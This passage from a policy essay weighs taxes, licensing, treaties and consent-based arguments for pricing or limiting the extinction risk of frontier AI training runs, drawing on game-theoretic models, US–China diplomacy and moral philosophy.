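On September 29, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to monitor its models, have an internal team check the controls, work with an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge of oversight. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the Accord sets no common testing method and creates no government-appointed auditor. It is not legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding",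 according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the meeting but did not sign.

The Accord could make models safer if the audits find real problems and the companies fix them. It would not slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed and no penalties. Gan concludes that each lab would gain as much as before from speeding up.

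Americans had an elected representative at the signing in Trump, but he had dismissed Amodei's concerns two weeks earlier, telling reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins", according to TheWrap. Nobody signed for future generations or for people in other countries, who would make up 96% of the dead in an extinction. The signatories agreed to keep meeting to set standards, which might later become law. Until they do, a member of the public who thinks a company has broken the Accord cannot enforce it.

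### Could AI agents do the bargaining?

Seb Krier, who leads frontier policy development at Google DeepMind, thinks AI could make possible many bargains that are now too expensive to negotiate. In an essay written in a personal capacity, he imagines that everyone will have an AI agent that negotiates for them based on their preferences. For example, a delivery truck's agent would face a higher charge for using a street where a child with asthma lives, and would either pay it or choose another route.

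Neighbours facing a property developer could form a bargaining club. Each would privately enter the lowest payment she would accept, and software would turn these figures into a single offer with the same price for everyone. Krier argues that this could stop one resident from blocking the others' deal to demand more money.

He does not think such bargains can handle catastrophic risk. He writes that a discovery that let one person threaten civilization "is not an externality to be bargained over" and that the state should forbid its use. His examples are mostly people who want to do harm, such as someone planning to release a pathogen. A lab that trains a risky model for profit is different, because it would respond to an offer of money. So it is worth checking how much lower negotiation costs would help with the obstacles described above.

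| Obstacle | What cheap negotiation by AI agents would change |
|---|---|
| Billions of parties | It would remove most of the problem if everyone had an agent. At one cent each, contacting 8.2 billion people would cost $82 million. |
| Free riders | Very little, because each person still gains if others pay. |
| Hold-outs | It would help only if the group could overrule them. |
| Future people | Nothing, unless somebody appoints an agent for them and decides what it should demand. |
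| Threats | It could make them worse, because a firm could demand money from everyone at once. |
| Disagreement about the risk | A little, because agents could share evidence faster, but they would have no past extinctions to learn from. |
| Contracts that a catastrophe would void | It could secure payments made in advance, but not promises about what happens afterwards. |
| Starting rights that decide the outcome | It might correct for the endowment effect, but not for differences in wealth. |

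Agents might try to prevent free riding with a contract that takes effect only if everyone signs. But if one American in 340 million refused, the others would write a new contract without her rather than give up their protection. An agent loyal to her would know this and refuse to sign.

The bargaining club has a similar weakness. The member whose figure sets the price can gain by exaggerating it, although Krier says members gain nothing by exaggerating because everyone receives the same price. Suppose 99 homeowners would each accept $10,000 and the hundredth wants $20,000. If all must agree, the price is $20,000, and she gains by asking for $25,000 if she thinks the developer will pay it. The club can stop her only by accepting an offer without her consent, which replaces the property rule protecting her with a liability rule.

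Krier would also discourage exaggeration by charging owners a regular tax on the price they claim. That might work for land, but with extinction risk it would tax people for putting a high value on their lives, and the rich could more easily afford the tax.

The agents might also have a conflict of interest, since they would probably run on models built by the labs they were negotiating with. Krier expects competition to drive out agents that don't serve their users. But people would find it much harder to tell whether an agent had accepted too little in exchange for their consent to an extinction risk than whether it had got them a good deal on insurance.

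AI agents could probably help more with bargains between labs. A few chief executives can already talk to one another easily, but they have trouble verifying what their rivals are training. An AI inspector that checked a lab's computing records and reported only whether the lab had kept an agreement would reveal fewer trade secrets than a human evaluator with an employee's access. The labs would still need the government's permission to make the agreement.

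## Setting the price when the harm crosses borders

The $340 billion tax on the example run is based only on American deaths, so it leaves out 96% of the people exposed. Even if lives are valued less where incomes are lower, the tax leaves out three-quarters of the world's expected loss.

Whether the tax counts American or world losses makes no difference to the example run, because even the American figure of $340 billion is far more than the $10 billion the firm hopes to gain. It matters for safer runs. Suppose the added risk is only 1 in a million, and the firm could halve it for $3 billion. Under a tax based on American losses, the firm wouldn't do so, because its tax would fall only from $3.4 billion to $1.7 billion. If the tax were based on the world's losses, it would fall from $14 billion to $7 billion, so the firm would take the precaution and prevent about 4,100 expected deaths.

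A government that counts only its own citizens ignores both the harm AI could do to foreigners and what they gain from it, such as new medicines. Ignoring the gains might lead it to stop a training run that would be good for the world. But the two mistakes don't cancel out when the government is deciding whether to take a precaution, because foreigners get the medicines either way.

A smaller country's tax would leave out even more people. Britain has about 70 million people, so a British tax based on British losses would ignore more than 99% of those at risk. Even the United States and China together have about a fifth of the world's population.

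Governments can choose to count harm to people in other countries. President Obama's officials included damage worldwide when they priced carbon dioxide. In President Trump's first term, officials counted only damage to the United States and discounted the future more heavily, which cut the price from roughly $40 a tonne to a few dollars.

### When development moves abroad

A firm can leave a country that charges the full price. Faivre and Cen warn that developers may move their computing to the country with the lowest taxes. The firm planning the example run would leave if moving cost less than the $10 billion it hopes to gain. A foreign rival might also do the run in its place. Economists call both outcomes leakage.

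Suppose an American tax stops ten runs like the example run, which removes a risk of 10 in 10,000. If four of them then take place abroad, and developers there are twice as dangerous, a risk of 8 in 10,000 comes back. The tax has still helped a little. If developers there are three times as dangerous, 12 in 10,000 comes back, and the world would have been safer without the tax. In general, the total risk falls only if

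share of runs that move × danger of a run abroad compared with one at home < 1

Only extra foreign runs count, since a run that a rival would have done anyway is not the tax's fault.

### What a leading country can do alone

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds a foreign rival to the 18-month takeoff scenario. The rival starts six months behind. It advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader, which closes 10.6% of the gap between them each month. Learning supplies 81% of its progress at first. But there is less to learn as the gap narrows, so the rival needs 12 months to catch a leader that stops. If its own research ran at a constant speed,

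catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / δ

where δ is the share of the gap that learning closes each month, and u is the ratio of learning to own research when the leader stops. With δ at 13% and u at 4, for example, the rival needs about 12 months.

The leading country therefore has up to a year to spend on safety before it loses its lead. The table shows the chance of a global catastrophe under several policies if the rival races at full speed. The middle column assumes the first country to finish can end the danger from the other, and the last column assumes both carry on until they finish.

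| Leading country's policy | If the winner ends the danger | If both carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Race at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Pause for 12 months and do safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Spend 5% of computing on capability research and 25% on safety | 41% | 86% |
| Move computing from customers to safety without slowing down | 57% | 99% |
| Do research only with older models | 87% | 97% |
| Cap the monthly hazard | 97% | 99% |

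The last two policies raise the total risk in the middle column when the leader has a rival, although they would make the leader's labs safer if it had none. They slow the leader late in the takeoff, when its models are most dangerous, and the rival catches up at that stage.

A tax on speed could go wrong in a similar way. The charge of $27 billion for each month saved would slow three racing labs to the pace that suits all of them, at which 0.06% of their computing goes to capability research. According to Gan, a foreign rival would overtake labs moving that slowly after about 14 months. If safety research stays at 5% of computing, the best share for capability research in a country acting alone is 2.5%, which leaves a 57% chance of catastrophe.

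A country that prices the risk on its own can still lower it, but it needs a clear lead and must keep most of the displaced runs from going to careless developers. It should either slow its labs early or pay for more safety work without slowing them. Even then, nearly all of the benefit in these figures depends on the winner being able to end the danger from the loser, which Gan assumes without explaining in detail.

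### Treaties that enforce themselves

Countries could avoid leakage by adopting the same charge, but no world government can make them sign a treaty or keep to it. The economist Scott Barrett argues that environmental treaties work when they are self-enforcing, meaning each country does better by joining and complying than by staying out.

Suppose ten identical countries can each take a precaution that costs $3.5 billion and is worth $1 billion to each of the ten. If all of them sign a treaty to do it, each gains $6.5 billion. But a country that drops out saves $3.5 billion and loses only $1 billion, so countries keep leaving until four remain. Those four each gain $0.5 billion. If another left, the last three would lose money by continuing and would stop too, so nobody else leaves. With four members, the treaty achieves 40% of the possible gain.

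If the precaution cost $9.5 billion instead, all ten countries would sign, but each would gain only $0.5 billion. This illustrates Barrett's discouraging result that, in simple models, a treaty attracts many members mainly when it achieves little.

The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, did much better. Nearly every country joined. Barrett gives much of the credit to its ban on trading those chemicals with countries that stayed out.

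William Nordhaus built on the same idea in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Members of his club would all adopt a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. He found that without such penalties, only agreements that do very little are stable, while a small tariff could hold together a large club. In the ten-country example, a $2.5 billion penalty on any country that leaves would keep all ten in. The threat is believable because a tariff earns money for the countries that impose it.

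### What could replace the tariff?

A club for AI would need to control something that outsiders want. Its members could refuse to sell outsiders advanced chips or rent them computing power, or could keep outsiders' AI products out of members' markets. Unlike a tariff, a refusal to sell costs the seller money, so chip companies would lobby against it.

Members could use market access to charge developers for the risk of training any model sold in their countries, wherever the training took place. Developers could not avoid the charge on those sales by moving abroad. But it would not cover a military programme, or a lab that keeps its best model for its own use.

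American export controls give some evidence about how well restricting chips works as a penalty. The most advanced chip that Chinese companies can buy with a licence is the H200, one of Nvidia's second-tier chips. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) that these companies have ordered few H200s while they try to build their own chips. He thought China's chipmakers were probably many years behind. If he is right, the controls still hurt, but each year of Chinese investment weakens the penalty.

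Chinese companies could also rent advanced chips in other countries. On November 16, 2026, the US Commerce Department announced a rule to stop this. It requires licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies based in the United States, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. A club that penalised outsiders by restricting their access to chips would also have to close loopholes and risk retaliation.

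The controls also lack an essential part of a club, the offer to let outsiders join. Members of Nordhaus's club would drop the tariff on a country once it adopted the carbon price. Trump has suggested selling China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, when they will no longer be the most advanced. A club would sell them as soon as China adopted the common charge on dangerous training.

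In Gan's scenario, hardware limits prolong the leader's lead modestly. Cutting the rival's own research speed by a quarter lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5. Halving what the rival learns from the leader, for example through better protection of trade secrets, lengthens it to 14.9.

### Why a pause gets harder to enforce

The AI Futures Project has proposed that the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause development in 2035 and restart it in 2040. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres. Gan asks how long two rivals would keep to such a pause if each stayed in only while staying left it better off.

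In Gan's main example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one secretly advances while the other waits, it gets 3.2 and the one that waits gets 0.6. Without inspections, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race.

Suppose inspectors discover a secret advance at an average rate of m times a month. This helps only if they do so before the cheat catches up, and the time available is called the response window, w. A country caught in time goes back to the race and gets 1.0. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of getting caught within the window reaches 32%, which requires

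m ≥ 0.383 / w

Monitoring costs each country 27m, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains by pausing. So m can be at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056, and the window has to be at least 6.9 months.

The window shrinks even if both countries are honest. Their AI models stay the same during the pause, but they keep installing chips. Their computing power doubles every six months, so a country that starts cheating later can catch up faster.

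| Months into the pause | Response window | Value of pausing, after monitoring costs | Better than racing (1.0)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 1.64 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.70 | No |

The agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. If monitoring costs half as much, it can last 31.8 months, and if it costs twice as much, it can't start. A two-month delay in restarting the honest country's labs shortens the limit to 10.9 months. If both countries promise to do the same safety research and inspectors can check it, the pause is safer and so more valuable, which extends the limit to 25.5 months.

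Rivals that are more evenly matched have less time. If the country six months behind has as much computing power as the leader, it can catch up in 4.4 months, and the two cannot reach an agreement unless monitoring becomes cheaper.

Gan takes the growth in computing as given. In this model, a treaty that also froze the number of chips would keep the window from shrinking. But inspectors would then have to watch chip factories as well as data centres, and customers would go without the extra computing.

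The exact dates mean little because Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost without evidence. The dates also describe fairly weak protection. At the lowest level of monitoring that deters cheating, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. Reducing that chance to 10% at the start of the pause would cost each country about 5.2, more than three times what it gains by pausing.

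The payoffs also assume milder dangers than the takeoff scenario does. With the scenario's own risks, the agreement works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so deadly that the leader would rather keep waiting than restart if the other side cheated, so its threat to do so is not credible. Safety research during the pause gradually makes the threat credible.

Past treaties show how much depends on inspection. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), verification is especially well developed for nuclear weapons, while the Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification and is notorious for violations. Nuclear inspectors check that a country's declarations are correct and complete. For an AI pause, checking completeness would mean looking for undeclared data centres.

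Inspections also expose secrets that a rival could use, which Gan's figures don't account for. Cryptography might eventually let a country prove what its chips have computed without revealing its models. But in one test, producing the proof for a single use of a fairly small language model took 803 seconds.

### Shared research or a shared limit?

Published safety research is a global public good, since any lab can use it. Suppose a project costing $5 billion would reduce everyone's risk of extinction by 1 in a million. That reduction is worth $3.4 billion to Americans and $14 billion to the world. The United States wouldn't fund the project alone, but if countries split the cost in proportion to their benefits, the American share would be about $1.2 billion and every country would gain.

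A dangerous training run is a global externality. Funding research elsewhere does not give the developer a reason to stop, so a charge or limit shared by countries is needed. A few rich countries can fund research for everybody, but a limit may fail if a single capable country stays out.

Gan's figures suggest that pausing and sharing safety research work much better together than alone. If both countries race until they finish, the chance of catastrophe is 99%. It falls only to 94% if the leader pauses for a year, or if both keep racing but the rival adopts half of the leader's progress on safety. With both measures, it falls to 47%. Sharing research would help less if it also helped the rival build more capable systems.

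### The US–China dialogue

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. Both governments said the talks were meant to "exchange views on risks and benefits", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The United States calls them the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and China calls them the AI Dialogue.

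On November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026), and it puts no price on risk.

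Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

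The incident channel also needs more work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to require their own AI companies to report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to tell each other about. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Such a channel could keep either government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it would not reveal secret AI progress during a pause because it relies on each government to report its own failures.

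The United States and China look unlikely to agree on a common charge or limit for now, since Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a Council on Foreign Relations panel that the September results might already be close to the most the two countries' relationship allows, according to VOA. McGuire still thought talks could help both governments understand the dangers, which they would need to do before either gave up much to reduce them.

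## Consent, rights and the limits of compensation

Even under a worldwide charge that counted every life, a developer that paid the full expected cost of a training run would be putting people at risk without their consent, and nothing could compensate them if the run killed them. People who object on these grounds ask what entitles a developer to impose the risk at all, and setting a price on the risk does not answer that question.

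### Could the winners compensate the losers?

The economic tools rest on a standard of efficiency that Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939. Almost every policy hurts somebody, so economists could recommend very little if they required that nobody be hurt. Kaldor and Hicks each proposed a test based on possible payments that nobody has to make. A change passes Kaldor's test if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. It passes Hicks's test if the losers could not afford to pay the winners to give it up.

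The safer version of the example run, with a 1-in-a-million chance of extinction, passes both tests if it is worth $45 billion to the firm. People around the world would accept an average of about $1.70 each, or $14 billion in total, as compensation for the risk. The run passes even if the firm keeps the whole $45 billion and pays nothing to the people who bear that risk, which amounts to 8,200 expected deaths.

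Kaldor's and Hicks's tests can give different results when a risk is large. In the earlier illustration of a 10% extinction risk, the labs' plans fail Kaldor's test because the labs can't afford the compensation the public would require to consent. The plans pass Hicks's test because the public can't afford to pay the labs to stop. Efficiency therefore can't settle the question until somebody decides whether the labs started with a right to impose the risk or the public started with a right to be free of it.

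Economists who defend hypothetical compensation often argue that losses even out over many policies, but this only works if the people who lose survive to benefit from later ones. A shopkeeper who loses trade to a new road this year may gain from a bridge next year. After an extinction, there would be no later policies. A Pigouvian tax doesn't solve this problem, since the government can keep the revenue instead of paying it to the people at risk. Soares's insurance scheme would at least pay people while they were alive.

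### Nozick on risks without consent

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick describes a person's rights as a boundary that others need her permission to cross. He asks why a society should ever forbid people to cross it without her permission if they pay her full compensation, meaning enough to leave her no worse off.

Nozick's first answer is that full compensation gives the victim only the least she would have accepted and leaves the rest of the gain to the person who crossed her boundary. In the safer version of the example run, the firm could afford to pay each person nearly $5.50, but a charge equal to the harm comes to only $1.70. People free to refuse might have held out for more. Nozick thinks the best way to find the price they would have agreed to is to let them negotiate.

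Nozick's second answer is that a rule allowing assaults for a fee would make everyone afraid, and nobody would compensate the people who were never attacked. A man who hears that someone got $2,000 for a broken arm may think the victim was lucky. He would feel differently if a stranger told him, "I may break your arm in the next month", and promised him $2,000 if it happened. Nozick contrasts this with temporarily losing a car, which few people would dread if they knew they would be paid for it.

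Extinction looks like the kind of harm that people fear no matter how much they are paid, though Nozick notes that a small enough chance of harm may frighten nobody. He adds that many acts, each too safe to worry about, can together pose a frightening risk. A hundred of the example runs would do so, since their combined risk is 1%. He thinks banning every such act would be too strict, but choosing which to allow, or taxing each one, requires a central authority.

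A ban on imposing any risk without consent would also forbid driving, because drivers cannot ask every pedestrian in advance. Nozick finds no principled threshold below which a risk is small enough to impose without consent. If stealing a penny violates someone's rights, a risk with an expected harm of one penny might too. If a life is valued at $10 million, a 1-in-a-billion chance of death is such a risk. Nozick sets out three possible rules. The table applies them to AI, which he did not discuss.

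| Rule | Survivable accident | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid the risk and punish whoever takes it, even if no harm follows | Would stop much ordinary activity if applied to every risk | Practicable, because only a few firms can create the risk |
| Allow it if the risk-taker pays the people it harms | Works if victims can prove their case and the risk-taker has the money | Impossible, because nobody is left to pay |
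| Allow it if the risk-taker pays everyone exposed | Very costly to administer | The only payment that could reach anyone |

Nozick suggests a way for victims of fatal accidents to get some benefit from the damages themselves. If a person's estate would be entitled to damages for her death, she can sell that claim to a company while she is alive. This could work for plane crashes but not for human extinction, because no company would buy a claim that fell due only after everyone was dead.

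Nozick also discusses the legal scholar Charles Fried's suggestion that people would agree to let one another impose normal risks of death. Each person accepts some danger from others and gains the freedom to pursue her own ends in the same way. This argument defends driving well, although Nozick objects that a child killed by a car never got the benefit. It does little to justify frontier AI, because almost nobody can impose a comparable risk in return. A defender would have to rely on what the public gains from using AI.

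Nozick thinks a society that bans a risky activity sometimes owes compensation to the people it restricts. An epileptic who is barred from driving might have driven all his life without hurting anyone, so the people made safer by the ban should help pay for his taxis. But Nozick thinks a factory's neighbours owe the owner nothing for stopping a very dangerous process. The firm planning the example run is more like the factory owner, so on this view the public should not have to pay it not to proceed.

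Nozick would allow an ordinary polluting activity only if those who benefit from it could pay for the damage, and he would then make them pay. This is in effect Kaldor's test with the compensation actually paid. Rabinowitz (1978), in *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, calls Nozick's solution for risky acts that are not aggressive "radically mistaken" and traces the fault to Nozick's method of reasoning from a world without a state.

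### One person's complaint against many

Under contractualism, a moral theory developed by T. M. Scanlon, an act is wrong if it violates principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People may object to a principle only on their own behalf, and their objections can't be added together. It would therefore be wrong to kill one man to spare ten million people a slight discomfort, because his objection is stronger than any one of theirs.

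Contractualists disagree about how to treat risk. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) uses the example of ten million people who never fly but live under flight paths, each with a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of serious injury from falling debris. "Ex ante" contractualists weigh each person's complaint before anyone knows who will be hurt. Each complaint is tiny, so they consider flying permissible. "Ex post" contractualists weigh the complaint of whoever ends up injured. Someone almost certainly will be injured, and losing an arm is worse than missing the benefits of air travel, so they consider flying wrong unless the victims receive enough compensation.

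Endörfer takes the second view, partly because of what the first implies about payment. An airline could pay $500,000 to each person it injures, or 50 cents in advance to everyone exposed to the risk. Before any accident, both are worth 50 cents to each person, so an ex ante contractualist has no reason to insist on paying the injured. If the airline raised the advance payment to $1, a person who cared only about the average payout would prefer it. But it seems callous to tell Jeb, an Amish farmer who has lost an arm, that the airline owes him nothing more because it already paid him a dollar.

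A firm that has paid for the risk of a survivable accident still owes something to the people it injures, which is a strong reason to keep damages alongside any tax on AI. No one could pay or collect damages after extinction, so any payment for that risk has to come beforehand.

Because nobody can compensate the dead, Endörfer would forbid many activities that are almost certain to kill someone. He makes an exception where an activity prevents more deaths than it causes. For example, he would let ambulances speed if this kills one person and saves two, but not if they are only delivering medicine for a cold.

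His threshold gives a strange result for extinction, which he does not discuss. Debris from a large number of flights will almost certainly hurt somebody, but the example run has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing anyone, though it would then kill everyone. Endörfer allows contractualists to discount harms that unlikely, so they might permit a run with 820,000 expected deaths while forbidding a building project that was sure to kill one worker.

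The ex ante view does no better. In a case from *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, officials can release a hazard over Florida, where it will cost one man a leg, or over California, where forty million people will each face a small risk of death. If each risk is 1 in 40 million, the ex ante view favours California, although one death is expected there. In the example run, each person's complaint is a 1-in-10,000 risk of death. If the run led to a medicine that raised one patient's chance of survival by a percentage point, her claim would be a hundred times stronger than anyone else's, and the ex ante view would favour her over 8.2 billion people. Both results are hard to accept, and they suggest that the number of people at risk has to matter when one decision endangers everyone.

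Contractualists can still object to how a developer treats people. Endörfer agrees that it would be wrong to point a gun with five bullets in its six chambers at someone's leg and pull the trigger, even if the shooter paid full compensation. Some conduct is wrong because it is unfair or takes away another person's control over her own life. The same objection applies to a firm that risks everyone's survival without asking them, even if the risk is small.

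### Which harms should have a price?

If people are entitled to safety, a tax or damages award lets a developer take it from them for a price, whereas a ban or licensing requirement forbids the developer from taking it without permission.

A price suits harms that people survive and courts can measure, such as stolen data or a damaged computer network. If the price is too low, officials can raise it after the first few accidents. After extinction, nobody would be left to measure the loss or correct the price, so the case for requiring permission is much stronger. Disasters that kill many people but not everyone fall in between. Damages can support the victims' families but cannot compensate the dead, so a government might require both a licence and insurance.

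A licensing rule cannot require zero risk unless the government wants to stop frontier development altogether. A regulator that allows runs with a risk of up to 1 in a million would refuse the original example run, however much the firm offered to pay, but could approve the safer version. Once the firm had its licence, a $14 billion charge for the remaining risk would give it a reason to make the run even safer.

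Human rights law offers another basis for requiring permission. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats the threat of extinction from AI as a right-to-life issue and argues that other human rights derive from the right to life. People do not normally lose a right because someone offers a fair price for it. But the right to life is also a reason to want useful AI, since UNESCO has encouraged governments to use AI to improve health and protect life.

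### People who may never exist

A wrong usually has a victim, so it is hard to say that extinction would wrong people who are never born because of it. In his Australian Treasury lecture, Andrew Leigh finds it hard to believe that future lives worth living have no moral value, and points out that citizens talk about being good ancestors. He may be right even if nobody's rights are at stake, because an outcome can be much worse without wronging anyone.

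A permanent catastrophe that left survivors would be different, since people born into it could complain about their lives. But a large event changes who meets whom and therefore who is born, so most of these people would not have existed without the catastrophe. If their lives were still worth living, they could not easily say that it had made them worse off, a puzzle that the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous. Most people would still think that whoever caused the catastrophe had done something terrible.

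Nobody can consent for future people as a parent does for a child, because the child already exists. A government could appoint a guardian for future people, who might accept a tiny risk in exchange for better medicine, but the guardian could not get compensation to the right people. If the developer paid into a trust fund, the money would go to people born after the AI had not caused extinction, who had lost nothing, and never to those whom extinction had prevented from being born.

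Damages and payments for consent need a recipient, but a tax doesn't, so only a tax can include the value of future lives. Counting future people therefore favours a tax over the other two, and it raises the rate. If the future is not discounted, the rate can rise without limit, and the tax then amounts to a ban. Counting future people changes the objection based on rights much less, because even someone who thinks that people who never exist have no rights can base the objection on the 8.2 billion people alive today.

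### When a fine becomes a price

Charging for a harm may also make people feel entitled to cause it. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini tested this in Israel for *A Fine Is a Price* (2000). For 20 weeks, they counted the parents who came late to collect their children from ten day-care centres. After four weeks, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about $3, for parents more than ten minutes late, while the other four changed nothing.

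The number of late parents at the six centres that introduced a fine eventually almost doubled. When those centres dropped the fine after twelve weeks, lateness stayed high. Parents who had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting may have come to see the extra time as a service they could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini also suggested that parents may have learned from the fine that nothing worse would happen to them.

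The danger with AI is that a charge could be too small to stop a risky run but large enough to make it seem legitimate. Some engineers now hold back because they think it is wrong to endanger strangers, and they might stop objecting once their employer had paid. A $340 billion charge would stop the example run regardless of anyone's objections. A compromise charge of $1 billion would not stop it, and might also weaken the staff's objections. If that effect lasted, as it did at the day-care centres, repealing the charge would not restore those objections.

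The study covered ten centres in one country and a very small fine, so it is weak evidence about companies making billion-dollar decisions. Lawmakers could also reduce the danger by setting a maximum level of risk that firms could not pay to exceed. A firm that exceeded it would be breaking the law, like a speeding driver, and could not claim to have bought the right to do so.

### The economists' replies

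Welfare economists reply that every policy accepts some risk. A government that permits cars instead of banning them accepts some road deaths in exchange for convenience. Growiec and Prettner treat AI the same way when they ask how high a chance of extinction a benevolent planner would tolerate for faster growth. The tolerable chance may be very low, but it isn't zero.

They also argue that refusing to name a price only hides it. Suppose a regulator forbids the safer version of the example run. The world gives up $45 billion to avoid 8,200 expected deaths, or about $5.5 million per death avoided. That is worthwhile if every life is valued at $10 million, but not at the income-adjusted average of $1.7 million. The ban therefore implies a value of at least $5.5 million per life, even if the regulator never calculated one. Leigh accepts that the probabilities may be unknowable, but thinks that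 abandoning cost–benefit analysis would leave governments without a disciplined way to judge how much extinction would cost.

The strongest moral reply is that delay also leads to deaths. The 820,000 expected deaths from the example run equal about five days of ordinary deaths worldwide, and those from the safer version equal about 70 minutes. If AI could eventually prevent most deaths, a regulator that spent a year deciding whether to allow the run might cause far more deaths than the run would in expectation. Someone dying of cancer might also gladly accept a risk that a healthy twenty-year-old would refuse.

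A believer in rights can answer that failing to save someone is not as bad as killing her, and that the sick have no claim to treatments that put everyone else's lives at risk. This is hard to apply as an absolute rule, since most people accept a little danger from ambulances to save more lives. But ambulances operate under traffic laws that the public can change. The economists have a good case that somebody must weigh the lives on each side, but a weaker one for letting the developer, or an economist, do it alone.

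### Can voters consent for everyone?

Democracies settle most shared risks by voting. No airport or nuclear plant has the consent of everyone who lives near it, but those people can vote for the legislature that sets the rules. Voting is a reasonable substitute for individual consent when the losing side can campaign to reverse the decision. It is a weaker substitute for extinction, which no later vote could undo, and an American vote would exclude the 96% of the world's people who live elsewhere. Even so, a legislature that debated and set a maximum risk would have a much better claim to speak for the public than a company's board.

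Polling suggests that Americans have not agreed to the present arrangement. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published a poll of 2,000 American adults. Only 5% supported fast, unregulated development, while 64% thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable. The polling firm, Bryson Gillette, reported a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points in *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). Wording alone is unlikely to explain a result as low as 5%, though a campaign group may choose questions that suit it.

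An Australian survey came closer than "proven safe" to specifying how much risk a regulator should allow. Of 933 people, 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial flying, which carries a 1-in-30-million risk of death per flight, according to the University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026). The university said experts' assessments of AI's risk were at least 4,000 times higher. To meet the flying standard, the firm would have to make the example run 3,000 times safer, which would still leave about 270 expected deaths worldwide. Noetel (2026), writing about the same survey, reports that nine in ten Australians said measures such as mandatory testing and independent audits would increase their trust in AI.

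Survey respondents can ask for aviation-level safety without giving anything up. AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), based on a June poll of 1,007 likely US voters, notes that pollsters have rarely measured the public's preferences against the trade-offs involved. People might accept a higher risk if the question mentioned a cancer treatment that would arrive a year sooner, or only a lower one if it mentioned their children.

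Many voters may not have considered the risk. The Existential Risk Observatory tests this by asking people to list three events that could cause human extinction within a century and counting how many mention AI. People who have never connected AI with extinction can hardly have consented to the risk. Warnings of extinction also do little to move voters. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk did worst in every demographic group, while jobs and children did best. A politician who wins an election by promising to deal with AI may therefore have a mandate to protect jobs and children, but not to decide how much risk of extinction the public should bear.
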